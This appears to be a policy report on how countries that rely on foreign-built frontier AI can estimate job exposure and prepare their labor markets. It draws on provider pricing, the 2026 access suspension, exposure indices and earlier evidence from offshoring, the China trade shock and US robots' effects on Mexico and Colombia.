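# How countries that import frontier AI can prepare their labor markets

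## How foreign-built AI reaches a country's workers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The same model can draft a letter, write software, read an invoice or answer a customer's complaint. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so the rest of the world buys access from them. A provider is a company that builds a frontier model and sells access to it. An AI-importing country is one whose firms and people rely mainly on frontier models that foreign providers control.

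Most countries import most of their technology. Frontier AI is an unusual import because it does work that people now do for wages, including work they do for customers abroad. The seller can also change the product or switch it off after the sale. A labor ministry in Manila or Copenhagen has to plan around decisions that foreign companies and governments make.

### Who builds frontier models and how they sell them

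At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts them with China, where dozens of companies build competitive models. These include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month of its release. The leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers, while Chinese companies often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. For an importing country, how the models are released may matter more than who is ahead.

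People and firms can subscribe to an AI service, usually for a monthly fee per user with limits on use. A firm that wants a model inside its own software can buy a pay-per-use connection called an API. The firm's programs send text to the provider's computers and receive an answer, and the provider charges by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Large customers often get the same models through a cloud contract with a company that already rents them computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Many workers also use AI built into software they already have, such as Word and Excel, without anyone at their workplace having chosen a model.

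A firm's bill for using foreign AI can be very small. If a model reads 10,000 invoices a month, with 3,000 tokens going in and 500 coming out for each, the total is 30 million tokens in and 5 million out. In November 2026 OpenAI charged large business customers $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes to $440 a month. It charged 10 cents and 50 cents for the small model GPT-6 Luna, which comes to $5.50. Processing the same invoices by hand at five minutes each would take about five full-time clerks.

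### What an importing government does not decide

The provider sets those prices and can change them. In June 2026 the strongest model in OpenAI's *API Pricing* was GPT-5.5, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By November the company's API rate for GPT-6 Astra was $10 and $50. Over the same months the price of a small model fell from $0.75 and $4.50 to $0.20 and $1.20. Finance ministries in importing countries had no say in the higher price of the best model or the lower price of an adequate one. Some rates are also temporary. An extra-fast mode for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard price through February 2027 and six times from March.

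Features and terms also vary by location. OpenAI charges 10% more when a customer wants its data processed in a particular region, and it withheld a preview of GPT-6.2 from customers whose data is processed in the United Arab Emirates.

The most extreme case is losing access altogether, which has already happened once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company disputed the reasoning but complied, disabling both models for all customers that day, including Americans. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that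 more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, and the rest of the world regained access to Fable about a week later. Anthropic and the US government negotiated the end of the suspension.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so foreign customers lost the best tool for about two and a half weeks but could fall back on the next best. A copywriter can tolerate that loss more easily than a firm that has built the model into its operations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that such controls could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a firm has already downloaded, but the firm has to supply the machines and staff to run it, and the model's developer can stop publishing new versions.

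### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers, reconciles accounts and explains the result to the owner. AI can automate a task, doing it in place of the worker, or augment the worker, who still does the task but more productively. AI rarely automates every task in a job, so the effect on the job depends on what happens to the remaining tasks.

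Displacement, the loss of jobs or hours when AI takes over tasks, reduces employment. Lower costs increase it because people buy more when prices fall. New tasks also increase it, since someone has to check the AI's entries or sell a service that nobody could afford before. The net result depends on the size of each effect, and a small calculation shows how much buyers' response to lower prices matters.

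Take a bookkeeping company with 100 clerks, and let AI take over tasks that fill 30% of their hours. The same volume of work now needs 70 clerks. If wages make up 60% of the company's price, the saving is worth 18% of the price. The AI bill eats up two points of that, and competition makes the company pass the remaining 16% on to its customers. How much more bookkeeping do they then buy? Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment becomes

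100 × 0.70 × 0.84^(−ε)

which gives 76 clerks if ε is 0.5 and 99 if ε is 2. If checking the AI's work creates five new jobs, the totals are 81 and 104. The technology is identical in both cases.

Software looks like a case of high elasticity. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a 78% rise in code uploads to GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. It also reports that American developer employment grew 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, and was still about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Microsoft sells coding tools and has an interest in this reading, though it concedes that the full effect on jobs is not yet clear. The rise in employment fits the theory, but an ordinary boom in technology spending could also explain it.

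When the AI provider, the employer and the customer are in different countries, the losses and gains can be too. For example, a clerk in Manila might lose hours while lower prices win customers for a firm in Texas and new tasks are created in San Francisco. An importing country can therefore lose overall even when the world as a whole gains.

### Four channels

Foreign-built AI reaches an importing country's workers through four channels, and several can run at once.

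Foreign-built AI can affect workers when local firms use it to automate tasks. A Danish insurer, for example, might use a model to sort incoming claims and stop hiring in its claims department. Firms well outside the rich world already use AI. Survey data in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) show that about a fifth of small firms across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Because these employers are in the country, its labor laws, taxes and unions can influence what they do.

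Foreign-built AI can affect a country's workers when foreign clients automate work they used to buy from that country. For example, when an American airline hands its booking line to a voice model, call-center agents in Cebu lose their shifts even though no Philippine firm has adopted AI. The World Bank cites one large freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies it cites suggest that AI could increase outsourcing, or find no measurable effect, so the decline on one platform is not strong evidence of a general trend. Each job automated by a foreign client costs the country more than a job automated locally, because the airline keeps the saving and the Philippines loses the wage without getting a cheaper service.

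Cheaper and better services raise real incomes, meaning what people can buy with their earnings. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 a student. A family that could not afford a tutor is better off even if its pay stays the same. Such gains don't reach everyone. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses, available over WhatsApp, helped only the owners who were already doing well.

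When a firm replaces workers with imported AI, part of the wages it once paid at home goes to a provider abroad. Suppose a Singapore law firm spends $100,000 a year less on paralegals and $10,000 more on a model. The $10,000 leaves the country, and the other $90,000 stays as profit or lower fees if the firm's owners and clients are local. How much leaves depends on the provider's price, and a provider with few rivals could charge $80,000 and still cost the firm less than the paralegals did. The government also loses the income tax on the paralegals' wages.

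### Three kinds of importing country

Which channel matters most depends on what a country's people do for a living.

Services exporters such as the Philippines and India sell call center work, software and bookkeeping to customers abroad. Much of this is business process outsourcing (BPO), in which companies contract out support work such as customer service, claims handling and data entry. The danger to these workers comes mainly from foreign clients, who may use AI instead. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, forecasts that perhaps half a million BPO jobs will disappear in India within three years. It argues that these industries grew on low wages, and that a model that costs almost nothing per extra call takes that advantage away. It adds that countries without a meaningful share of the AI supply chain have little leverage and few policy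 options left. Exporters can also sell AI-based services themselves. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, is giving Anthropic's model Claude to 50,000 of its employees and building products on it for clients.

A rich early adopter, such as Denmark or Singapore, has many office workers, high wages and firms with money to spend on software. Local automation and payments abroad matter most there. The World Bank estimates that 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are open to automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Microsoft estimates that 63.4% of Singapore's working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, about twice Denmark's 31.2%. The worldwide figure was 17.8%. These estimates count anyone who used such a product during the period, so they are a poor guide to how much of the use happens at work.

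A low-income country with few exposed office jobs, such as Rwanda, has less to lose from AI for now. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank, nearly 90% of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people and more than half work for themselves, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality. These workers could gain from cheaper services, if those services reach them. In April 2025, only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT.

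A country can fit more than one of these categories. India's software districts belong with the services exporters, but much of its countryside has more in common with Rwanda, so a national plan has to account for both. Rwanda, meanwhile, has spent years trying to attract the kind of remote digital work that India sells.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank sets out three steps for countries that import AI: adopt, adapt and advance. Adopting means using existing AI tools, adapting means fitting them to local languages, laws, data and equipment, and advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before, and the World Bank argues that most countries can gain substantially without taking the last.

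That argument rests mainly on cost. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on course to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output of $681 billion. Because others have already paid that expense, a country can rent a strong model or download an open-weight one and modify it, as the makers of SEA-LION did for Southeast Asian languages. The World Bank also appeals to history. The countries that gained most from steam or electricity were those that laid the foundations and quickly built uses on top, and they were not always the inventors.

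A practical reason to adapt foreign-built AI is that it can work poorly in local conditions. One AI tool that checks eye photographs for diabetic damage rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in the training images. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

The weakness of this advice is that it depends on someone continuing to sell or publish good models on acceptable terms. The World Bank warns that the opportunity is shrinking, since the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Chinese open-weight models offer some protection. So does the World Bank's suggestion that national systems work with several providers, which would have reduced the impact of the June shutdown on any country that had followed it.

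Adopting and adapting AI tools is meant to help a country gain from AI, but it does less for workers whose customers live abroad. The Philippines could adopt every tool available and adapt each one to Tagalog and Cebuano, and an American airline could still automate its booking line there. The World Bank finds that AI is not yet replacing large numbers of jobs in most developing countries, but that pressure is already growing in call centers and back offices.

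## Measuring which jobs are exposed and how soon

To prepare for that pressure, a labor ministry needs to know how many jobs AI could take over, how many it could make more productive, and how fast employers are likely to act. Researchers have largely settled on a method for counting the jobs. How fast employers will act is much harder to estimate, and it affects the result more.

### From tasks to a national figure

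The analyst first scores tasks by how far generative AI could automate them. Outside the United States, the most usable scores come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, which built them in 2025 with a Polish research institute. The two organizations scored nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations by combining the judgments of 1,640 workers with an expert review and an AI model. The Polish list matches the international classification of occupations, so other countries can use the scores.

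The next step is to combine the task scores for each occupation, using their average and spread. Suppose two jobs both average 0.5. In one, every task scores 0.5. In the other, half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1, so the worker can hand the high-scoring tasks to AI and spend more time on the rest. The ILO index uses both measures to sort exposed occupations into four groups, called gradients. Occupations in gradients 3 and 4 score high on most tasks, and the clerical jobs among them are candidates for automation. Those in gradients 1 and 2, such as psychologists and office managers, have lower and more mixed scores, and AI is more likely to augment their work.

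Finally, the analyst weights the occupations by the country's own employment data. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) did this for 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers, and found that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, against about 15% in low-income ones. The World Bank used the same method to estimate that 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries and 14.2% in rich ones are open to automation. The shares of jobs that could gain from AI are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%, according to a World Bank statement quoted in Himal Press's *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones*. Poorer countries have few clerks, whom AI could replace, but many shop assistants and drivers, whom the index places among the workers AI could help.

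A ministry should check whether the exposure estimate for its country uses that country's own data. Where a country lacked detailed occupational data, Gmyrek and colleagues borrowed them from a similar country, chosen by its mix of jobs, internet use, region, income and population. The Philippines is not listed among the countries with detailed surveys, although few countries have more at stake in call centers. A statistics office with its own labor force survey can replace the borrowed numbers.

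Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, use the ILO scores differently. For each of 141 countries they compute an average:

national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × that occupation's score) ÷ all workers

Luxembourg has the highest average exposure score, at 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, at 0.14. Nearly 70% of Burundi's total comes from subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers, who have low scores but make up most of the workforce, so its score doesn't mean that AI could take 14% of the country's jobs. The average is useful for comparing countries, but the number of jobs in gradients 3 and 4 is a better guide when planning for layoffs and retraining.

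A ministry with very little data can estimate national exposure fairly well without either index, because the white-collar share of employment alone explains 91% of the variation between countries that Murugan and colleagues measured. They also found women more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, because more women do office and sales work. In the Philippines, average exposure is 0.296 for women and 0.221 for men. India is an exception because many women there work in farming and household businesses.

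All of these figures cover jobs at home but not income from abroad. Murugan and colleagues add exposure through remittances, the money that migrants send to their families. Tajikistan's direct exposure is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries they measured. But its remittances equaled 47.9% of GDP in 2024 and come mostly from Russia, which scores 0.298. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's exposure to 0.300.

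That adjustment looks too large, since it puts Tajikistan slightly above Russia itself. Adding remittances to GDP and weighting the exposure of each by its size gives about 0.25. The method also assigns migrants Russia's average exposure, though many Tajiks there work on building sites, where AI can do little of the work for now. Still, AI's effects on jobs abroad can reach a country through remittances. This applies to Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador too, where remittances, mostly from the United States, equal about a quarter of GDP. A labor ministry in such a country needs to watch the foreign industries that employ its migrants.

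### Who is online and what they really do

AI can't help workers without access to it, so Gmyrek and colleagues accounted for internet access in 49 countries. They used survey answers where they had them and a statistical model elsewhere. The model was right in 83% of the cases they could check. Of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could augment (gradients 1 and 2), 66.9 million had no internet access.

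Workers in exposed jobs are far less likely to have internet access in the poorest countries. In Mali about 12% of jobs are exposed, and only a tenth of those workers are online. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of them have internet access in Poland, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

Most workers whose jobs AI could automate are already online. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% have such jobs, and 72% of those workers are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption before the benefits.

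The evidence for this is limited because the surveys mostly measure internet access at home or personal use of devices, not the connection at work. A bank can automate a teller's job whether or not the teller has internet at home. Poor connections may therefore protect clerks even less than the figures suggest, while some shop assistants counted as offline could benefit from AI through an employer's phone.

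Exposure also depends on what people with a given job title actually do. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries, in which workers said how often they read reports, solve problems, advise people or do physical work. In poorer countries, workers in the same occupations do less analysis and more manual and routine work. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated exposure of Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka and raises that of Japan and Singapore.

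A ministry can't simply copy this adjustment. Many of the surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only cities, and the researchers had to infer much of what workers there do from their use of computers. They also adjusted only the countries' average scores and did not move occupations between gradients, so there is no corrected version of the 4.5%. The best remedy is to add a dozen questions about daily tasks to the next national labor force survey.

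### What usage data add

Exposure scores are predictions, and usage data can help check them. In *From predictions to practice*, the World Bank compared scores with a week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in November 2025. Highly exposed occupations mostly used Claude heavily, and very few occupations combined high exposure with low use, or low exposure with high use. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but relatively little use.

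Murugan and colleagues tested their national index against data from three companies. Exposure explains 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use and 61% in Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption. In Microsoft's data, adoption is about 20 percentage points higher for each 0.10 increase in exposure. But once they account for income and the white-collar share, exposure explains almost none of the remaining variation. The test confirms that rich countries with many white-collar workers use more AI, but it supports the task scores less than it first appears to.

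Usage data are more useful for showing who has started using AI. In middle-income countries, IT workers account for 48% of Claude use and teachers for 24%. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) build an index of how concentrated the value of AI use is among occupations. The index is close to 1 in developing economies, where almost all the value comes from a small group of professionals, and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in rich ones. They estimate that the time AI now saves worldwide is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, and find that AI use spreads more slowly where English is not an official language.

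Anthropic's usage data come from Claude alone, so a country whose office workers prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek will look less advanced than it is. Microsoft's measure covers many more products, including Chinese ones, but it counts people who use AI, not the tasks they use it for. A bank that sends its claims through an API may barely show up in either, even if it has stopped hiring clerks, so a ministry needs to ask employers directly.

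### A country with 50 million workers

At the World Bank's average rates, AI could augment 8.1 million jobs and automate 2.25 million in a middle-income country with 50 million workers. If 15% of the jobs it could augment lack a connection, workers in the other 6.9 million could benefit soon.

To estimate how many exposed jobs will be lost, the ministry also needs to know what share of them are in firms that use AI to automate work, and what share of those jobs disappear. The World Bank's survey of firms in six developing countries gives a starting point for the first share. On average, 10% of firms there used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, or automated a process with AI, while twice as many used chatbots. Among American firms with 20 or more workers, 42% used agents or automated a process.

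The bookkeeping formula from the previous section is enough to estimate the share of jobs lost. In the low case, AI takes over 30% of clerks' hours and customers respond strongly to lower prices (an elasticity of 1.5), which leaves 91 of every 100 clerks. In the high case, AI takes over 50% of hours and customers respond weakly (an elasticity of 0.5), which leaves 59.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
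| Jobs that AI could automate | 3.5% of 50 million = 1.75 million | 6% of 50 million = 3 million |
| Share in firms that automate with AI | 10% | 42% |
| Jobs in those firms | 175,000 | 1.26 million |
| Share lost within three years | 9% | 41% |
| Jobs lost | about 16,000 | about 520,000 |

The low case uses 3.5% instead of 4.5% because workers may do less automatable work than their job titles suggest. The high case uses 6% to allow for improvements in models since the ILO scored its tasks, and it assumes that local employers catch up with larger American firms within three years. A ministry should replace all of these assumptions with its own.

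The high estimate is more than 30 times the low one. Exposure, which researchers have measured most carefully, contributes a factor of only 1.7, compared with 4.2 for adoption and 4.6 for the share of jobs lost. A ministry would therefore learn more by asking employers twice a year which tasks they have automated than by refining its exposure index.

The 10% and 42% are shares of firms, not jobs. Large firms adopt AI more often and employ more clerks, so the share of jobs is probably higher. The survey also leaves out government offices, informal businesses and firms with fewer than five workers. Jobs that serve foreign clients need a separate estimate, and new tasks would offset some of the losses.

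### Looking ahead to 2035

For longer periods, the World Bank has scenarios based on 48 countries that count all exposed jobs, including those AI could augment. In the moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035. If these countries also shift toward office work as richer ones did, the share reaches just above 30%.

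Only the advanced scenario assumes that AI spreads to routine manual work. In that scenario, 10% of the remaining occupations become exposed each year, and more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035, including many in factories and on farms. In the country with 50 million workers, that would be at least 25 million jobs, compared with 12.5 million in the moderate scenario. The World Bank calls the moderate scenario the most likely, but both annual rates are assumptions, so a country with many factory workers should plan for the advanced scenario too.

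Adoption could change much more than exposure. The World Bank projects that the share of people in these countries who use AI will grow more than tenfold by 2035 if adoption follows the usual curve for new technologies, and nearly twentyfold if poorer countries are on course to close the gap with rich ones by 2055.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Exposure scores go out of date. The ILO's reflect what workers and experts thought feasible in 2025, and some other indices are older. Murugan and colleagues describe an influential American index built from a list of what models could do at the time, such as summarizing medium-length documents. AI has since moved from producing text to carrying out complex tasks by itself. A clerk who searches three computer systems for a missing form might have looked safe when chatbots could not open those systems. Heavy AI use in occupations with low scores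 is a warning sign that the scores may be out of date. Each year the ministry should rescore the main tasks in its largest office occupations, using a current frontier model, and publish the date of the scores with the results.

Job titles borrowed from American data cause a different error. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether automating each of 18,797 tasks from an American list was economically feasible under local conditions in 124 economies. Automation included robots and ordinary software as well as AI. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgments changed from exposed under American conditions to not exposed under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations also changed more in low-income countries, where the typical correlation with the American ranking was 0.76, compared with 0.95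 in high-income countries.

There is some reason to doubt a language model's assessment of work in Mali, but the local scores predicted firms' technology use better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23. An analyst can also spot poorly fitting scores without a model. If the jobs rated highly exposed include many workers who rarely use a computer or a document, the scores don't fit the country.

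The most common mistake is to read exposure as a forecast of job losses. In the example, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI could automate 2.25 million jobs, but the three-year estimate ranges from 16,000 to 520,000. If a ministry announces the 2.25 million figure and few layoffs follow, it will struggle to be believed when layoffs do come.

Low exposure can also be misleading, because the 4.5% of jobs that AI could automate in poorer countries include many of the best ones. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which the office jobs that helped women and young people into good work in rich countries never appear in poorer ones. This would not show up in layoff counts, so the ministry would have to track how many young people find their first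 office job each year and whether that number is keeping up with the number of graduates.

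## What offshoring and import competition teach about adjustment

The example country in the previous section could lose 16,000 jobs or 520,000, depending mostly on what employers do with a technology they can already buy. Economists faced a similar uncertainty twenty years ago, when cheap internet connections let American companies buy office work from India. They have since had time to check those forecasts. They have also followed the American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition, and measured how the use of robots in the United States affected jobs in Latin America.

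### Jobs that could move and jobs that did

In 2006 Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30–40% of the total, could eventually go abroad. For a firmer estimate, Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily the work could move abroad. Dentists and farmers scored near zero because they have to work at a particular place in the United States. Scores for other occupations depended on whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment, and whether that whole unit could move. Data entry scored 100, bookkeeping clerks 84 and most factory work somewhat lower. Occupations scoring above 50 employed 28.9 million people, 22% of the workforce, and a looser cutoff gave 29%.

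Blinder warned that his estimate counted jobs that might move, and that far fewer would. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) distinguishes offshoring, which is something a firm does, from offshorability, which is a feature of a job. Forrester, a research company, had already forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would actually leave by 2015, roughly a tenth of the service jobs in Blinder's first guess.

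A decade later, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019) matched Blinder's scores to census data for 414 occupations. Jobs with high scores had grown no faster or slower than jobs with low ones. However, the share of people working from home had grown in the high-scoring occupations. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do remotely, but many employers used the technology to let Americans do it from home. Ozimek adds that clients value a shared language and culture, and that quality matters more than cost in skilled office work.

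Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, an online marketplace that profits from remote work. The test also counts only American jobs. An occupation can lose a lot of work to other countries and still grow at home if demand rises fast enough, so the result doesn't show that little work moved. India built a large industry on offshored work, and its labor ministry would have learned little from American employment figures.

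A ministry with an AI exposure estimate should list everything employers could do with the technology before forecasting layoffs. An insurer with a good model can cut its claims staff, but it can also settle claims faster with the same staff or take on small policies that used to lose money. The twice-yearly survey of employers should also start early. Blinder complained in 2009 that nobody knew how many American jobs had already moved abroad, so nobody could correct the forecasts along the way.

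### Towns that lost factories

With Chinese imports, economists made the opposite mistake and expected too little harm. Standard theory assumed that workers move easily between industries and regions. It predicted that if furniture factories closed in Hickory, North Carolina, their workers would find other jobs or leave, and pay would fall slightly for similar workers across the country.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested this on 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They gave each zone a score:

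exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 2000 × growth in Chinese imports as a share of that industry's US market)

A furniture town scores high on exposure to Chinese imports, and a town whose factories make things China doesn't export scores low. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would make it harder to tell what Chinese competition caused. To isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity, the three economists used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

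"On the Persistence of the China Shock" estimates that Chinese competition cut the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, a little over half of the total fall. Other work made up for very little of this, since 86% of the loss translated into a lower overall employment rate. Employment in the affected areas was still depressed in 2019, about nine years after China's share of American manufacturing imports stopped growing.

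The method compares places with one another, so it can't measure the effect on the country as a whole. Economic models suggest that the United States gained slightly overall, partly through cheaper goods. But Autor and colleagues calculate that real incomes dropped in many areas, even with generous estimates of how much prices fell.

The harm stayed local partly because industries cluster. When a town's main industry shrinks, its suppliers, tax revenue and public services shrink too, which makes the town less attractive to new employers. Towns with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst. Some manufacturers created new jobs in design, management and marketing, but mostly in richer and better-educated cities. The US government offered aid and retraining to workers displaced by trade, but government payments of all kinds replaced little of the lost income, and most of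 the increase in payments came through Social Security and Medicare.

### Why the workers stayed

The later study *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used government earnings records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It found that the affected places eventually gained more jobs than they had lost. This fits with the earlier result because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, which kept the employment rate low. Young people and immigrants took most of the new jobs, which were mainly in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools. About two-thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

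Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, report that most U.S. factory workers exposed to Chinese import competition stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. Young people who never took factory jobs accounted for more than half of the long decline in factory employment. Workers who began in the top third of earners had caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019, while those in the bottom third were much more likely to lose their jobs.

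Workers in the affected areas also became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons but don't test them against each other. Moving costs money, and people have less of it after a bad year. Family, a sense of belonging and falling living costs also keep people where they are. Other places that could use a furniture worker's skills were often losing factories too.

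A government that judged recovery by the number of jobs in a district would have concluded that these towns had recovered by about 2013. To avoid this, a statistics office can identify everyone employed in a threatened industry in a given year and report their earnings each year after that, wherever they live and work. Countries with social security records can do this at low cost.

### Other countries' robots

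Mexico and Colombia are a closer precedent for an AI-importing country than the American towns that faced import competition. The US government could have limited those imports, but Mexico and Colombia had no power over the robots that American factories installed.

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) studies 1,805 local labor markets in Mexico from 1990 to 2015. Only the 251 that had maquiladoras (factories that assemble imported parts for export) in 1990 were exposed to American robots. Faber calculated each area's exposure from its export jobs in each industry, the number of robots American firms added in that industry, and how much the industry had relied on Mexican goods. American firms might have bought robots because Mexican workers were scarce, so Faber used robot purchases in nine European countries to rule that out. In an area with average exposure, the employment rate grew 0.43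 percentage points less than it would have with no exposure, which adds up to about 270,000 jobs nationally. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, as they would if production had moved back to the United States or never left.

Other studies also find that Mexico lost exports, but they disagree about jobs. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found that one more robot per thousand American workers cut the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Total wage employment didn't fall, because gains in some areas offset losses in others. *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Ripani) reports that employment in Mexico rose. The loss of export work is therefore well established, but the 270,000 figure depends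 on the method.

Colombia is a cleaner test because it had only 124 industrial robots of its own in 2016, so almost any effect of robots on its jobs had to come from abroad. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler et al., 2020) uses social security records and the number of robots per thousand American workers in each industry to estimate that the 70,000 robots American firms added between 2011 and 2016 reduced formal employment in Colombia by 63,000 to 100,000 jobs. The effect was weaker where more people worked informally, which suggests that street trading and odd jobs absorbed some of those who lost formal work.

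*US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025) then followed 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. Those in highly exposed industries earned 1.4% less than those in industries with little exposure, but they spent no fewer years in work. People who changed employers within their industry avoided a loss, while those who changed industry or moved to another area lost the most. The first study found more dismissals, but the second found that exposed workers left their jobs less often. Reduced hiring could explain part of this difference, since a study of people who already have jobs misses those who never get one. The safer conclusion is that American robots cut Colombian pay and exports, and that 100,000 lost jobs is a high estimate.

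A labor ministry can use the same kind of score for AI. It needs the number of people in each district who serve foreign clients, by type of work, and an estimate of how much of that work the clients are automating. Take a city with 200,000 workers, of whom 30,000 answer calls for foreign companies and 10,000 keep their books. Suppose clients cut their purchases of call handling by 20% and of bookkeeping by 10%:

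(15% × 20%) + (5% × 10%) = 3.5% of the city's jobs, or 7,000

In a country of 50 million workers, a loss of 7,000 jobs is 0.014% of employment, too small to show up in a national survey. If the city recovered as slowly as the American factory towns, with 86% of the loss turning into lower employment, about 6,000 fewer people would be working there years later. Some districts will score far above the national average, and the ministry should identify them before layoffs start.

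### Where AI differs

AI resembles Chinese imports and American robots in that foreigners make the decisions, the losses fall on a few places, and the gains spread thinly across everyone who pays lower prices. Three differences affect how far a government can rely on the comparison.

AI can spread faster than Chinese imports or industrial robots did. China took 24 years, from 1991 to 2015, to raise its share of the world's manufacturing exports from 3% to 18%. Robots need engineers to install them, and Faber notes that installation can add 40–150% to a robot's price, whereas a company can connect to a new AI model on the day of its release. Reorganizing work around the model takes longer, so job losses will lag behind releases. Still, much of the American adjustment to Chinese imports happened through retirement, as older workers stayed on until they retired and nobody replaced them. A call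 center staffed by 28-year-olds can't shrink that way if its clients leave within three years.

AI also affects different workers than import competition did. American towns with more college graduates coped better with Chinese competition because growing industries wanted to hire graduates. Many of those industries sell office work, which AI now does. Shops, clinics and schools can still take people on, as they did in the factory towns, but an accounts clerk with a degree who moves to one of these jobs may take a steep pay cut.

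Importing countries have an advantage this time because AI providers sell to everyone. American furniture makers lost customers to Chinese chairs and had little use for the chairs themselves. The effect was different when Chinese goods were parts and materials. Autor and colleagues note that Japanese areas whose industries imported heavily from China gained jobs, thanks to cheaper inputs and growing exports. A French study found that firms lost jobs when Chinese imports competed with their own products, but not when the imports resembled the inputs they bought. AI can be a competitor or an input, since the same model can let an American airline close its booking line in Cebu and help an accounting firm there serve more clients. Colombian factories had 124 robots, so they barely used the machines they were competing against. Local firms in importing countries don't have to repeat that if they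 can get a good model at a tolerable price.

### The services route to growth

Being able to use imported AI well matters most for countries that planned to grow by selling services. Starting with low wages, South Korea raised its GDP per person from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020 by exporting textiles, then steel and ships, then electronics. Manufacturing now offers fewer such opportunities, and Kenya, for example, has turned to online services and plans to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years.

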